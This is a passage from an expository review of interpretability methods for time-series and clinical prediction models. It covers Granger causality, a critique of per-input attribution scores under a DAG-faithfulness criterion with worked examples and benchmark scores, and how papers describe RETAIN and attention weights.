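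Even a correct finding of Granger causality may not identify a cause in the world. For example, an infection might raise a patient's heart rate within an hour and a marker of inflammation in the blood half a day later. Past heart rates would then improve the forecast of the marker, but slowing the heart with a drug would not change the inflammation.

A real cause can also fail the test. If an insulin pump adjusts its dose so well that blood glucose stays constant, past doses add nothing to a forecast of glucose. The insulin still affects glucose, which would soon rise if the pump were switched off.

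### The case against one score per input

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (July 2026) calls for explanations that identify which inputs a trained model depends on directly. This goal lies between comparing forecasts and identifying causes in the world. The paper argues that existing methods that give each input one score can't reliably identify those inputs, because an early reading in a time series also predicts the later readings that the model uses.

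The paper represents a model as a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a graph whose arrows never form a loop. An arrow runs from an input to a forecast if the forecast still depends on that input once all the other inputs are known. An explanation is "DAG-faithful" if it implies the same pattern of dependence as this graph. This requires that an input score zero if it adds nothing once the others are known, and that two models get the same scores if they agree on all data that can occur.

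Scoring a reading by how far the average forecast moves when only that reading is known can give the same score for a model that uses the reading and one that ignores it. For example, two successive readings, X₁ and X₂, might be measured as differences from their averages, with X₂ equal to half of X₁ plus random noise. One model forecasts f₁ = X₂, which ignores X₁, and another forecasts f₂ = X₂ − X₁. If X₁ is 2, X₂ is 1 on average, so f₁ averages 1 and f₂ averages −1. Both have moved by 1 from their usual average of 0, so X₁ gets the same score in both models.

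For the other requirement, suppose there is no noise, so X₂ is exactly half of X₁. The model f₃ = X₂ + (X₂ − ½X₁) makes the same forecasts as f₁ on all real data, because the bracketed term is always zero. But its gradient with respect to X₁ is −½, so a gradient method will assign importance to X₁.

The paper reports tests of a range of methods on models of these three forms. The table shows some of the scores for X₁, which should be zero for f₁ and f₃ and positive for f₂. KernelSHAP is a standard way to estimate Shapley values, and ShapTime and TS-MULE are adapted to time series.

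| Method | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

These results support a narrower conclusion than the paper draws. It states that Shapley values give X₁ credit under f₁ however one fills in the missing inputs, but KernelSHAP's score there was zero. This is as expected from the example with two temperature sensors, where drawing the missing input from its overall distribution gave no credit to the sensor that the model ignored. The paper also marks Dynamask as passing all three tests, but it counts Dynamask's 0.01 for f₂ as a correct detection and TS-MULE's 0.01 for f₁ as a false alarm.

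The graph itself fails when one reading determines another, which is the same problem that duplicate inputs cause. In the example without noise, once either X₁ or X₂ is known, the other adds nothing. By the definition, neither reading gets an arrow to the forecast, although the forecast varies with them.

Whether f₃ depends on X₁ is also partly a matter of what one wants to know. Changing X₁ alone moves the forecast, which matters to someone worried about a faulty sensor but not to someone who wants to know which readings carry information in normal use.

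The argument does apply to IMV-LSTM's importance vector in one respect, because a single number per variable can't show whether the variable acts directly or only through another one. But the paper discusses attention only briefly, noting that nothing formally ties the weights to this kind of dependence, and it tests no attention model. Its alternative is a table with one entry for every combination of source variable, target variable and time lag. For the 17 series and ten time steps of the indoor-temperature data, that would be 2,890 numbers. Computing them so that they meet both requirements remains an open problem. Since the graph describes what a model has learned, even a perfect graph would not show what causes what in a patient.

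### How papers describe the weights

Many papers take RETAIN's interpretability as given. In their 2024 COVID-19 benchmark, Gao and colleagues include a table of which models are interpretable. They give RETAIN one tick for visits and another for features, meaning that it can identify the most important visit and the most important risk factors within it. They add that interpretability lets clinicians understand how a model reaches its predictions and make reliable decisions. Their experiments measured only predictive accuracy. The ticks fairly summarize what RETAIN outputs, but a reader could easily take them as a finding that those outputs are correct.

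The survey *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021) calls RETAIN the best-known model of its kind and cautions against reading an element's attention weight directly as its contribution to a medical prediction. This warning applies more to heat maps of α than to RETAIN's contribution scores.

Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026) word their claims more carefully in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*. They trained a transformer to imitate a slow simulator of reactor accidents. They cite RETAIN and the Temporal Fusion Transformer as precedents for reading attention over time, but note that researchers still dispute whether such weights are faithful. They present their own attention maps as "descriptive evidence and not as proof of a mechanism".

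They also checked whether the patterns in their example held across a sample of 42 simulated accidents. The model's self-attention put its largest weight on the newest time step about 95% of the time. A second set of weights, used to pool the time steps for the final forecast, tended to be larger when conditions in the reactor were changing quickly. This correlation was positive in 38 of the 42 accidents, but its median was only 0.27.

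Jeong and colleagues are slightly less cautious when they say that an analyst needs to see which transitions the model "responded to" and offer the pooling weights for this purpose. That is a claim about influence on the output, which a correlation between the weights and events in the reactor can't establish. They did show that the pooling layer matters for accuracy, since removing it lowered the median R², a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, from 0.919 to 0.461. To show that the highlighted moments drove the forecasts, they would have had to change the readings at those moments and see whether the forecasts changed.
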